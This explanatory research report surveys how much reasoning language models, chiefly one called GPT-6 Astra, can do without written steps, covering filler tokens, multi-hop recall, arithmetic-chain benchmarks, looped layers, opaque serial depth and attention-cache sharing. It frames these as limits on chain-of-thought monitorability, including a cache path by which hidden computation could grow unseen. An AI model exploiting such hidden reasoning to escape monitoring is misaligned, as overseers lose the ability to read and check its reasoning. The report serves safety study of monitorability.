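Filler provides 13% of the gain from written reasoning in mathematics, while meaningless text provides 77% and 87% of the gain in recall. The difference is large, but the recall percentages are less certain because the scores with real reasoning come from a separate calculation that may not cover exactly the same questions. They also describe single answers, and the content of the reasoning mattered more across many attempts. Opus 4.5 could use up to 12,000 tokens for its written reasoning, far more than the count to 300. But longer counts did not raise its score, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the remaining 40 points.

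The recall results also seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning helps little on simple factual questions. A likely explanation is that reasoning doesn't help with facts a model can already produce immediately, while SimpleQA-Verified is full of facts that are hard for models to retrieve. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the weaker models gained the most.

Writing out steps especially helps with problems in which a model has to track something that changes at every step. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) compared versions of open models that write out long reasoning with versions that answer more directly, on five tasks that combine recall with this kind of tracking. The reasoning versions did consistently better, often by a large margin. Their training also differed, so the written text may not account for the whole gap, but it does give them a place to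 store the current state.

How much a model needs written steps also depends on the size of the problem. According to Baherwani and colleagues, most of the models available in mid-2026 solved more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written steps. The models' scores on four-digit multiplications ranged from 32% to 99%, and five-digit ones were still too hard.

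## September 2026: GPT-6 Astra's results without written steps

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the model on competition mathematics without written steps and put its 50% time horizon at 30.9 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3.6 minutes. Both results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

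Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about three doublings. At the rate Ward and colleagues had measured, one doubling every 373 days, that would take just over three years.

AISI returned to the subject in December with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's findings, Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested before it solved problems that take those students at most about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty. Astra's lead is about sevenfold on these figures and almost ninefold on the September ones.

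### Could Astra have seen the problems?

AISI warned that the 30.9 minutes might be too high because of contamination, meaning that some of the problems or their answers had appeared in Astra's training text. AISI also had limited time for testing.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the rerun of the Think Fast tests, reports two results that make large-scale memorisation unlikely. The rerun included 897 competition problems, apparently from Greenblatt's set, and Astra got 77% right. On this set alone, the median estimate of its time horizon was 24 minutes, with a 95% interval of 17 to 41. The interval could be that narrow only if Astra's success rate fell clearly as the problems got longer. A model that had memorised the answers should do about equally well on short and long problems, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on well-known collections.

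Astra also did better on these problems when filler tokens came before the answer, which would be odd if it had memorised the answers.

Neither result rules out that Astra had seen some of the problems before, which would lengthen its horizon. But both suggest that it worked out most of the answers, and the 24-minute figure is fairly close to AISI's.

### A test suite with too few hard tasks

Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the 37 benchmarks in the rerun, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Such benchmarks are saturated, meaning they are too easy to measure the limits of a model's ability.

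This makes it hard to estimate a horizon, because the method depends on success falling as tasks get longer. Across the whole suite, Astra's success had little relation to how long the tasks take people. It caught 99% of the harmful cases in SHADE-Arena when it could read the agent's reasoning, although people take a long time to review those records. It solved only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles, which take people much less time.

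The testers fitted the usual curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks and got a horizon of 2.5 hours and a slope of a = −0.276. With that slope, doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by only 21%, below METR's minimum of 28%. When the testers repeatedly resampled the benchmarks and questions, the median horizon was 7.2 hours, with a lower limit of 13 minutes and no meaningful upper limit.

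They therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every one. This gave a slope of −0.554 and a horizon of 18.7 minutes.

These two numbers determine the rest of the curve. At an 80% success rate, the odds of success are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Since the odds equal (t/h)ᵃ, the human time at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is

t = h × 4^(1/a) = 18.7 × 4^(−1.805) ≈ 18.7 / 12.2 ≈ 1.5 minutes

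The 80% horizon is 12 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six for software tasks with written steps. The 80% horizon also depends much less on the imaginary tasks, because the real benchmarks contain plenty of short tasks. Without the imaginary tasks, the 80% horizon is 60 seconds, and the 50% horizon falls from 150 minutes to 18.7.

The assumption that Astra would fail all the long tasks is hard to defend in detail. The testers argue that a no-CoT horizon of 32 hours is implausible, and that a model that fails short sudoku and KenKen puzzles would presumably fail longer ones. A reader objected that the curve fitted to the real results does not predict the assumed failures, so the assumption needs other evidence.

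Even when fitted with the imaginary tasks, the curve gives Astra a 26% chance of solving a two-hour task, although the testers had entered 0% for tasks of that length. Every benchmark counted equally, so the imaginary ones made up almost a quarter of the data.

To see how much the assumption matters, the testers varied the number of imaginary benchmarks and the lengths of their tasks. This table shows the results when the shortest imaginary tasks take two hours:

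| Imaginary benchmarks | Median 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The lower end of the interval stayed between 6 and 13 minutes in every version tried, but the upper end depends almost entirely on the assumption.

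They also estimated the horizon without the saturated benchmarks and got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this removes the tasks that Astra does best. Overall, they put the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The lower bound of 8 minutes is well supported, but the narrower range is an informed guess, and AISI's result on mathematics is the best evidence for it.

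### Scores by kind of problem

GPT-5.5's horizon of 3 minutes has a wide interval too, so the scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of improvement than the two horizons. Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, with an average gain of 19.5 points. The last column of this table gives Astra's median horizon on each benchmark, where the results allow one:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
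|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% | – |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% | – |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% | – |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% | – |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% | – |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
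| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3% | 35% | 1.6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

(The two ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid.)

The two models' test conditions differed. GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times, with its reasoning setting at "none". Astra answered each question once, at "low", with a new system prompt that told it not to plan or check anything. The new prompt may have helped Astra a little, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

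Many of the largest gains came on tasks that seem to need several steps in a row. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten look-ups. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 had completed chains of four look-ups more than 75% of the time when the prompt contained the tables it needed. Astra predicted the results of computer programs correctly in 98% of test cases, up from 54% for GPT-5.5.

Astra remained weak on sudoku and KenKen. People solve these puzzles by trying a number, following the consequences and going back if they meet a contradiction, which is hard to do in a single pass. Chess puzzles also involve searching ahead, yet Astra more than doubled GPT-5.5's score on them. Recognising familiar patterns may help more in chess, where the same tactics recur in many games.

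A half-hour horizon is therefore a poor description of Astra's general ability. Astra has an even chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take people about 24 minutes, but on KenKen it has an even chance with puzzles that take people about 15 seconds. The arithmetic benchmark can't show progress, because GPT-5.5 had already solved all of it.

Astra also did well without reasoning tokens on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, under the standard test conditions, Astra scored 35.2% with the reasoning setting at "none" and 62.7% at the highest setting. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, describes a second set-up in which OpenAI software preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between calls. In that set-up, Astra scored 96.7%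 at "none" and 98.6% at the highest setting.

These scores don't measure no-CoT answers, however, because a game takes many moves and the model runs again after seeing the result of each one, so it can spread its work over many forward passes. The settings also don't predict performance well here. Under standard conditions, Astra scored 17.5% at "low", half its score at "none".

### Filler tokens

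Astra gained more from filler tokens on competition mathematics than Opus 4.5 had. The testers put a count from 1 to some number after the problem:

| Length of the count | Change in Astra's score |
|---|---|
| No filler | 77.1% (baseline) |
| 10 | +2.1 points |
| 50 | +6.5 points |
| 100 | +9.5 points |
| 500 | +12.4 points |
| 1,000 | +11.6 points |

The 95% interval for the gain at 500 is 10.0 to 14.6 points. Opus 4.5 had gained about 6 points from a count to 300.

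With the count to 500, Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 89.5% without writing any reasoning steps. That is close to the 90.6% that Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, scored with written reasoning on what appears to be almost the same set of problems.

Filler helped little or not at all on the other tests. Adding 500 tokens of it raised the score on the science questions by 3.7 points. It made no difference on the look-up chains, where Astra already had a perfect score. On a set of numerical-answer questions about strategic scheming, using a count to 10 as filler lowered the score by 14 points.

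Astra got 23% of the mathematics problems wrong without filler, but it could solve more than half of those when filler gave it extra positions to work in. Filler lets a model do more in parallel but not more steps in a row, so this gain suggests that most of the failures were not due to a lack of serial depth.

### New chains of recalled facts

Rohan Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the problems behind its 30-minute horizon, so he wrote 24 prompts that the model could not have seen, most of them multi-hop questions. He gave each prompt to both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, collecting 540 answers per model. None of the answers used reasoning tokens.

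The longest question asks for a chemical element and starts from Albert Einstein's birthplace. It takes six hops:

1. Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. The longest river that flows through Ulm is the Danube.
3. The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube is Belgrade.
4. Belgrade's international airport bears the name of the inventor Nikola Tesla.
5. "Tesla" has five letters.
6. The element with atomic number 5 is boron.

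Subramani also asked shorter versions, which start further along the chain:

| Starting point | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it also had to recall where Einstein was born, which is a well-known fact. This suggests that the length of the chain matters, not just how obscure the facts are. But the 20% is only four correct answers out of 20, and some of those could be luck, since most surnames have between four and ten letters and a model that guesses a light element will sometimes be right. Luck is unlikely to explain the 62%, because Sol got only 4% on the same question.

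In another question, the models had to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. The grain is rice, so the answer is Richard Feynman. Astra always got this right and Sol never did. Subramani then replaced "sake" with the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. Astra was still right every time, while Sol was right 5% of the time.

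This longer version also has about five hops, but Astra may not need all of them. Japan and grain are enough to suggest rice, even if the model never identifies sake. It is harder to see how a model could get from Ulm to boron in the Danube question without passing through Tesla.

Subramani concludes that Astra's limit is roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and that Sol's is two or three. Astra clearly improves on the models that Greenblatt tested in January 2026, which scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. But Subramani repeated a few questions many times, whereas Greenblatt used large sets, so the exact limit could change with different questions.

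Both models failed completely at a cipher in which each pair of letters stands for the letter midway between them. For example, "oy" stands for T, because O and Y are the 15th and 25th letters and T is the 20th. The prompt gave one decoded message and asked the model to decode another. Once someone knows the rule, they can decode each pair separately, so the serial depth is low. The difficulty may be that the model has to infer the rule and apply it in the same pass. Individual letters are also hard for the model to identify, since a token often contains several of them.

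Subramani estimates that people who know the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra sometimes gets wrong. That is far below Astra's time horizon in mathematics. Competition problems may take people half an hour partly because they have to find the right approach and do a lot of routine calculation. Following a chain of facts takes them much less time, but each hop can't start until the previous one is finished.

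### Long chains of arithmetic

The most direct test of long calculations is LatentMathBench, which Maarten Baert describes in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026). It generates random programs with a few variables. In the published example, a, b, c and d start at 8, 9, 2 and 3, and 20 lines change them one at a time by adding, subtracting, or dividing and rounding down. The model must give the final value of d as a single number.

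After every line, the prompt has a comment that invites the model to think of the variable's new value. The model can't write anything there, but it can compute at those positions, as it can with filler tokens. Baert used Subramani's instruction to answer immediately and discarded any answer for which the model had used reasoning tokens, though Astra never used any.

The number of lines overstates how long the chain is. In the example, nine of the 20 lines have no effect on the answer, because later lines overwrite their results or never use them. The serial depth is only eight:

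- b = 9 − 3 = 6
- b = 6 − 2 = 4
- c = 9 − 4 = 5
- c = 5 // 4 = 1
- c = 4 − 1 = 3
- c = 4 + 3 = 7
- a = 7 − 3 = 4
- d = 4 + 5 = 9

The 9 in the third line and the 5 in the last come from shorter branches. A model that works from top to bottom can't identify in advance which lines matter, so it may well compute the others too.

Baert measured the length at which each model succeeds half the time. Astra's was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. These ratios imply that Sol could handle chains less than twice as long as GPT-4 could. Most of the improvement since 2023 thus came with Astra. (In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), the company reports that no-CoT reasoning improves when the underlying model predicts text better, and with some changes to its design.)

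Baert then found that Astra could correctly answer some long problems without doing all the steps. In programs with many lines but only one variable, it could predict the result statistically. Rounding down helps make this possible. Any number from 0 to 7 gives 0 when divided by 8 and rounded down, so after such a step it no longer matters what came before. The tiny networks Liang and Pan studied had benefited from the same kind of information loss when they kept only remainders.

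To prevent this, Baert wrote two new versions. One only swaps the values of variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise xor, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 xor 3 is 110, or 6. Multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others, but addition, subtraction and xor can produce any value, so the most obvious statistical tricks no longer work.

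Baert thinks the bitwise version with one variable is probably the best test of purely serial calculation. There are good reasons to agree. A model could combine swaps in pairs, as with card shuffles, or replace a series of additions with a single sum. But when xor steps come between the additions, the order matters and there is no similarly simple way to merge the steps.

All the models scored lower on the new versions, but Astra's chains were still about three times as long as those of any other model tested. Guessing therefore explains part of its original lead over Sol, but not most of it.

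The comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show whether Astra would beat models from other companies. Baert also tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's system blocked the requests as an apparent attempt to reverse-engineer or copy the model.

Baert's programs and Subramani's questions present their steps in opposite orders. A program starts with the first calculation, so a model can compute each result near the line that produces it and use it at later positions. Lin and colleagues found that their small network did this when the equations were in a convenient order. The six-hop question ends with Einstein's name, which leaves almost no later positions for the six hops. This probably helps explain why Astra can handle many more steps in the programs than in the questions, as a reader of Baert's post suggested.

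## September to December 2026: whether looped layers explain the jump

Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model uses looped layers, a design that runs the same block of layers several times on each token. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that the loop covers only part of the network, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. Looped layers are an obvious candidate to explain Astra's results because each extra run gives the model more steps of computation before it has to write anything.

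OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the "depth of the computation graph" of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more details later. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks Astra probably has looped layers, but he points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

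### How looped layers work

A looped model usually has a few opening layers, a middle block that runs several times, and a few closing layers. According to *LoopCD* (2026), a model with p opening layers, a block of k layers that runs d times, and l closing layers stores the weights of p + k + l layers, but each token passes through p + kd + l layers.

Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, is a well-documented example with 3.5 billion weights. It has two opening layers, a block of four and two closing layers. With 32 runs, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. It processes a token as follows:

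1. The opening layers turn the token into a hidden state.
2. The block takes this hidden state together with a list of random numbers and produces a new list.
3. The block runs again on the new list and the same hidden state from step 1, so the original input stays available in every run.
4. After the last run, the closing layers turn the result into a prediction.

During training, the number of runs varied at random around an average of 32, so users can choose the number themselves. The table shows Huginn's scores on the GSM8K word problems when it could write out its steps:

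| Model | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained with a single run | 180 billion | 2% |
| Huginn, 32 runs | 180 billion | 10% |
| Huginn, 1 run | 800 billion | 0% |
| Huginn, 32 runs | 800 billion | 42% |

The extra runs clearly help, but the model in the first row had only eight layers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that running four layers 32 times is better than having 128 different ones.

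Huginn was not good at silent reasoning, even with 132 layers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that it scored far lower on GSM8K when it had to answer without written steps. Its hidden states during arithmetic showed little evidence of step-by-step calculation, although the methods used could have missed it. Huginn is small and had little training by current standards, but its results show that depth alone is not enough to make a model good at silent reasoning.

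Looping gives a model another chance to use the facts it stores, but doesn't let it store more. In the Tesla question, a model that arrives at 86 in layer 20 can't use a link from 86 to radon in layers 8 to 12, because those layers have already run. If the model runs layers 5 to 24 twice, the 86 passes through layers 8 to 12 on the second run, and the model can find radon.

### Opaque serial depth

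Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do before its results have to pass through something a person can read. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a simple function to one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step together. Adding four numbers in pairs therefore takes two steps, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

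Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- First layer: multiply (1) and apply a function (1), which makes 2.
- Second layer: multiply (1), add four numbers (2) and apply a function (1), which makes 4.
- Output: multiply (1) and add four numbers (2), which makes 3.

The total depth is 9. A different arrangement of the same calculation might take fewer steps, so this method gives an upper limit.

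People can read every token an ordinary transformer writes, so the depth count restarts at each token and covers only one forward pass. The depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the length of a hidden state. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. The limit is 11,662 steps for the longest text the model accepts.

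For a looped transformer, L is the number of layers each token passes through, p + kd + l. Huginn with 32 runs counts as 132 layers. A 60-layer model that runs its middle 30 layers twice counts as 90, and one that runs all its layers twice counts as 120. Astra could therefore have looped layers and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4.

That factor also depends on what OpenAI counts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The two models use about the same number of weights per token, but the calculated depth was 11,268 for Gemma and 4,096 for the other model. Pachocki did not say whether he meant layers, elementary steps or something else.

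Depth limits how many steps a model can do in sequence, but a model may use only a fraction of its depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) therefore treats its measure, NLS depth, as a rough guide to a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. On the original version of LatentMathBench, Astra handled chains about seven times as long as GPT-4 did. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, most of that improvement must come from something other than depth.

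### Greater capability at a similar depth

Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the jump to Astra being more intelligent, and says neither looping nor training against written reasoning is responsible. Raschka attributes most of the jump to better training methods and data.

The best argument for this view is that earlier models probably used little of their depth. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Llama 3 8B on sums such as A − B + C, although the two are the same size. A network with only 12 layers learned seven-step chains. GPT-4 is much larger than any of these, so it may well have had enough layers for longer chains than it could solve.

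Subramani objects that "more intelligent" isn't an explanation, because some specific mechanism must let the model recall more facts and do more with them. That is a fair criticism of what OpenAI has said so far, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI is wrong.

The timing is harder to explain. Models improved greatly between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the gain in chain length on LatentMathBench came with Astra. Steady progress in training would not normally produce such a jump, though small networks do sometimes improve suddenly. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), one looped network needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts, then learned chains of up to 19 with very little further training.

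Contamination and statistical shortcuts can explain at most part of the jump. Subramani largely dropped his suspicion of contamination because of the results on his own new questions, and Astra kept most of its lead on the versions of LatentMathBench that block shortcuts.

### A second look-up of the same facts

Subramani hypothesizes that looping helps far more than expected from the added depth. A second run lets the model again look up facts stored in early layers. It also passes on a hidden state, which can hold much more information than the single token a model writes.

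Kohli and colleagues compared looped and ordinary networks of equal depth. They trained both on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two facts, but left 5% of the facts out of those questions. The test questions combined two of the left-out facts. An ordinary eight-layer network never answered any of them correctly, no matter how long it trained. A four-layer network run twice learned to answer them, and running it four times cut the training time needed by more than two-thirds. The ordinary network could identify what linked the two facts but could not retrieve the second fact.

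Each token passed through eight layers in both the ordinary network and the one with two runs, so depth can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence for Subramani's hypothesis.

More runs also let the network solve longer chains. A network trained with six runs learned chains of 13 facts and could solve chains of 17 with more runs during the test. For a network trained with eight runs, those lengths were 16 and 24. But too many runs made the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

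Experiments by Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) suggest that one extra run could be enough to take a model from Sol's two or three hops to Astra's four or five. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, they examined Kohli and colleagues' networks, one of which answered 80% of six-hop questions after only two runs of its four layers.

In another of these networks, they replaced the part of a hidden state that represented the current bridge with the corresponding part from a different chain. After one more run, the next two entities in the chain matched the replacement in 81 to 98% of cases, and the third did in 31 to 71%. So a single run covered two or three hops. When they made the replacement after the first run, the final answer changed to match it in 79 to 97% of cases.

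Massoli and colleagues also inserted states from chains that had reached the same entity by a different route. The network still gave its original answer more than 99.5% of the time, so it had learned a representation of each entity that the next hop could use regardless of the route. Balesni and colleagues had suggested that ordinary models fail to combine two invented facts because they lack such representations.

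In a separate experiment with invented biographies, facts became readable earlier in looped networks. With 50,000 people to remember, these networks had half of their final readable information about 40% of the way through their layers, while networks with the same number of different layers reached half only after more than 80%. Early recall leaves more layers for the next step, but its timing depends on training. Looped networks trained to predict the answer after every run had nearly all the information after the first run.

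These networks were tiny, and the ones that followed chains had trained on little else. Looping also doesn't always work, as Zhang and Chen's plain looped networks showed when they failed. A second look-up is useful only if the first run passes on its result in a form the second can use. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy, with much less training, from a design that gives the next run a word-like version of the result as well as the hidden state.

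Astra also improved on tasks that supply all the facts in the prompt, such as LatentMathBench. Subramani's hypothesis can be extended to these tasks, because arithmetic facts such as 4 + 5 = 9 are also stored in the weights. Llama 3 8B adds only in the second half of its layers. Running such layers a second time could let a model use the result of one sum in the next, but no one has tested this on Astra.

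### Changing the training text instead

An ordinary network can also learn to combine facts left out of its two-hop training examples if the training text presents those facts differently. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer GPT-2-type network on a similar test, with 200 invented entities and 5% of the facts left out of the two-hop examples. Without changes to the text, the network answered almost none of the questions about those facts correctly.

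They then showed the network each individual fact in a second format as well. "Birth year" is the third item in a two-hop question such as "Barack, wife, birth year" but the second in the individual fact "Michelle, birth year", so the new format added a meaningless placeholder to move it to third. The network eventually answered all the questions about left-out facts correctly, although it had seen no two-hop examples that used them.

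Venuto and Venuto also removed parts of the new training text to see which ones mattered:

| Change | Result on left-out facts |
|---|---|
| Placeholder format only for the left-out facts | Failed |
| Placeholder format for only some of the left-out facts | Partly succeeded |
| No two-hop examples at all | Failed |

So the network needed two-hop examples to learn to combine facts, and a shared format to combine facts that weren't in those examples.

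This result weakens the inference from Kohli and colleagues' comparison. Their ordinary network failed because of the combination of its design and its training text, and changing either can solve the problem. The result also offers the kind of mechanism that Subramani found missing from OpenAI's explanation, because better training data could have taught Astra to use its facts in more positions. But the experiment covers only two hops, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI changed its data in this way.

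### Sharing the attention cache

The limits on depth described so far assume that results from late layers can reach early layers only through written tokens. This assumption fails for some looped designs because of how they store information for attention.

When a transformer processes a token, each layer saves some numbers in the attention cache, also called the KV cache, for later tokens to read. In an ordinary transformer, layer 10 reads only what layer 10 saved for earlier tokens, so information moves forward in the text but never down to a lower layer. A looped model can keep a separate set of entries for every run of its looped layers, with the same effect. But the cache then grows with the number of runs, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that this can make many designs impractical on devices with little memory.

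Geiping and colleagues saved memory in Huginn by letting runs share entries. If the cache has room for 16 runs, run 17 overwrites what run 1 saved, run 18 overwrites run 2, and so on. With 32 runs, this opens a path from late runs back to early ones:

1. For token A, run 17 saves its numbers in the place that run 1 had used.
2. For the next token, B, run 1 reads from that place and gets the result of A's run 17.
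3. B's own run 17 builds on that result and saves its numbers in the same place.
4. Run 1 of token C reads them, and the chain continues.

Each token adds 16 runs of four layers, or 64 layers. After 100 tokens, the chain can be about 6,400 layers long, although no single token has passed through more than 132 layers. In such a model, opaque serial depth grows with the length of the text, even if the text is only dots, and limiting the number of runs per token doesn't prevent this.

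Huginn scored no lower on a conversation test when it used a shared cache, even one with room for only four runs. This doesn't show that Huginn used the path for longer calculations. Results elsewhere are mixed. Raschka reports that Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, did worse with a shared cache, so its makers released it with separate entries for each run.

It is not publicly known whether Astra shares its cache in this way. Pachocki's statement rules out a chain that keeps growing if he meant the longest path through the whole text, but not if he meant the number of layers each token passes through.

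Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, draw the same distinction for a model that deliberately feeds each token's final hidden state into the processing of the next token. They also tested "thought tokens", extra positions where the model refines its hidden state without writing anything. The table shows how well different designs predicted text, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better:

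| Design | Time per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary layers | 1.0 | 0.818 |
| 16 layers, run twice | 2.0 | 0.804 |
| 32 ordinary layers | 2.0 | 0.798 |
| 16 layers with feedback | 1.1 | 0.798 |
| 16 layers with feedback and a thought token | 2.3 | 0.783 |
| 32 layers with feedback | 2.2 | 0.780 |

Running 16 layers twice gave 70% of the improvement from using 32 different layers. Feedback from the previous token gave the full improvement and added hardly any time per token, but training took more compute. When Huang and colleagues removed the link from each thought token to the next word, the score worsened from 0.783 to 0.792.

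So a path through earlier tokens can help as much as doubling the number of layers. But the study measured only how well the models predict text, which is weak evidence of how well they carry out chains of reasoning.

Even if Astra had such a path, it might not explain the tests in which the answer is the first token. The path requires token A to finish run 17 before token B starts run 1, but AI systems normally process all the tokens of a prompt at the same time, so token A's late results don't exist yet when token B starts. Huang and colleagues faced the same problem in training and had to approximate the feedback with repeated parallel passes. Cache sharing is therefore not a likely explanation for Astra's immediate answers, and is a more serious concern for models that write long texts.

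### Comparisons that would decide

The most informative experiment would train two models on the same text and pass each token through the same number of layers. One model would repeat a block, and the other would have different layers throughout. The results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Both models match Astra | Better training |
| The looped model does much better, especially on chains of recalled facts | A second look-up |
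| The looped model loses its lead when each run has its own cache entries | Cache sharing |
| Both do much worse on new problems that block shortcuts | Contamination or shortcuts |

A fair comparison is difficult because a model with different layers throughout has more weights and can store more facts. Massoli and colleagues therefore tested two ordinary versions, one with layers of the same width and one with narrower layers and about as many weights as the looped model. Raschka describes a larger study, *SMELT*, which matched computation, weights and cache size in models with up to 54 billion weights. *SMELT* estimates that looping reduces the training computation needed for equally good predictions by 7 to 18%. This saving is useful but much too small to suggest a sevenfold increase in the length of chains. Testing matched models like these on LatentMathBench and multi-hop questions would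 be far more informative than comparing their predictions.

Only OpenAI can retrain Astra without loops, but outsiders could test whether its depth grows with the length of the text. They would give it chains of additions and xor steps that are too long for it to solve, then add more and more filler before the answer. If Astra's depth is fixed, the longest chain it can solve should stop growing at some point. If the longest chain keeps growing as filler is added, there is probably a path through the cache. Astra's gain on competition mathematics levelled off at about 500 filler tokens, but those problems don't show whether it had run out of depth.
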